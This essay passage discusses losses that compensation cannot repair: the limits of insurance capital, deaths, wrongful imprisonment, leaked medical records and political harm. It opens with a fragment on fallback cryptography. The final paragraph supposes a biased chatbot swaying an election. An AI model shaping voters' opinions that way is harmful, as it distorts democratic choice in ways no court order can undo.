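Building in a second method adds complexity, and attackers can sometimes trick software into using the weaker of the two. Organisations also have to spend money and effort on it years before they know whether they will need it. Still, most organisations that now have to replace their cryptography would be glad to have a second method ready.

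### Losses that money cannot repair

Compensation depends on enough people escaping the harm to pay for it. Paying $100 to each of eight billion people would cost $800 billion, roughly the total capital of the reinsurance industry, which insures insurance companies. If the same event also damaged insurers' investments, they would have less money just when everyone was filing claims.

Money can't fully compensate for some losses, even when only one person suffers them. It can replace stolen savings, but it can't bring back someone who died after following bad medical advice, or return the years an innocent person spent in prison because detectives believed a false tip. Paying a patient whose medical records leaked doesn't make the records private again, and a correction won't reach everyone who read the records.

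Political harm may be the hardest to repair. If researchers found that a biased chatbot had probably changed the result of an election two years earlier, the government would already have passed laws, appointed judges and signed treaties. A court could order a new election, but voters would still hold the opinions the chatbot had helped form.
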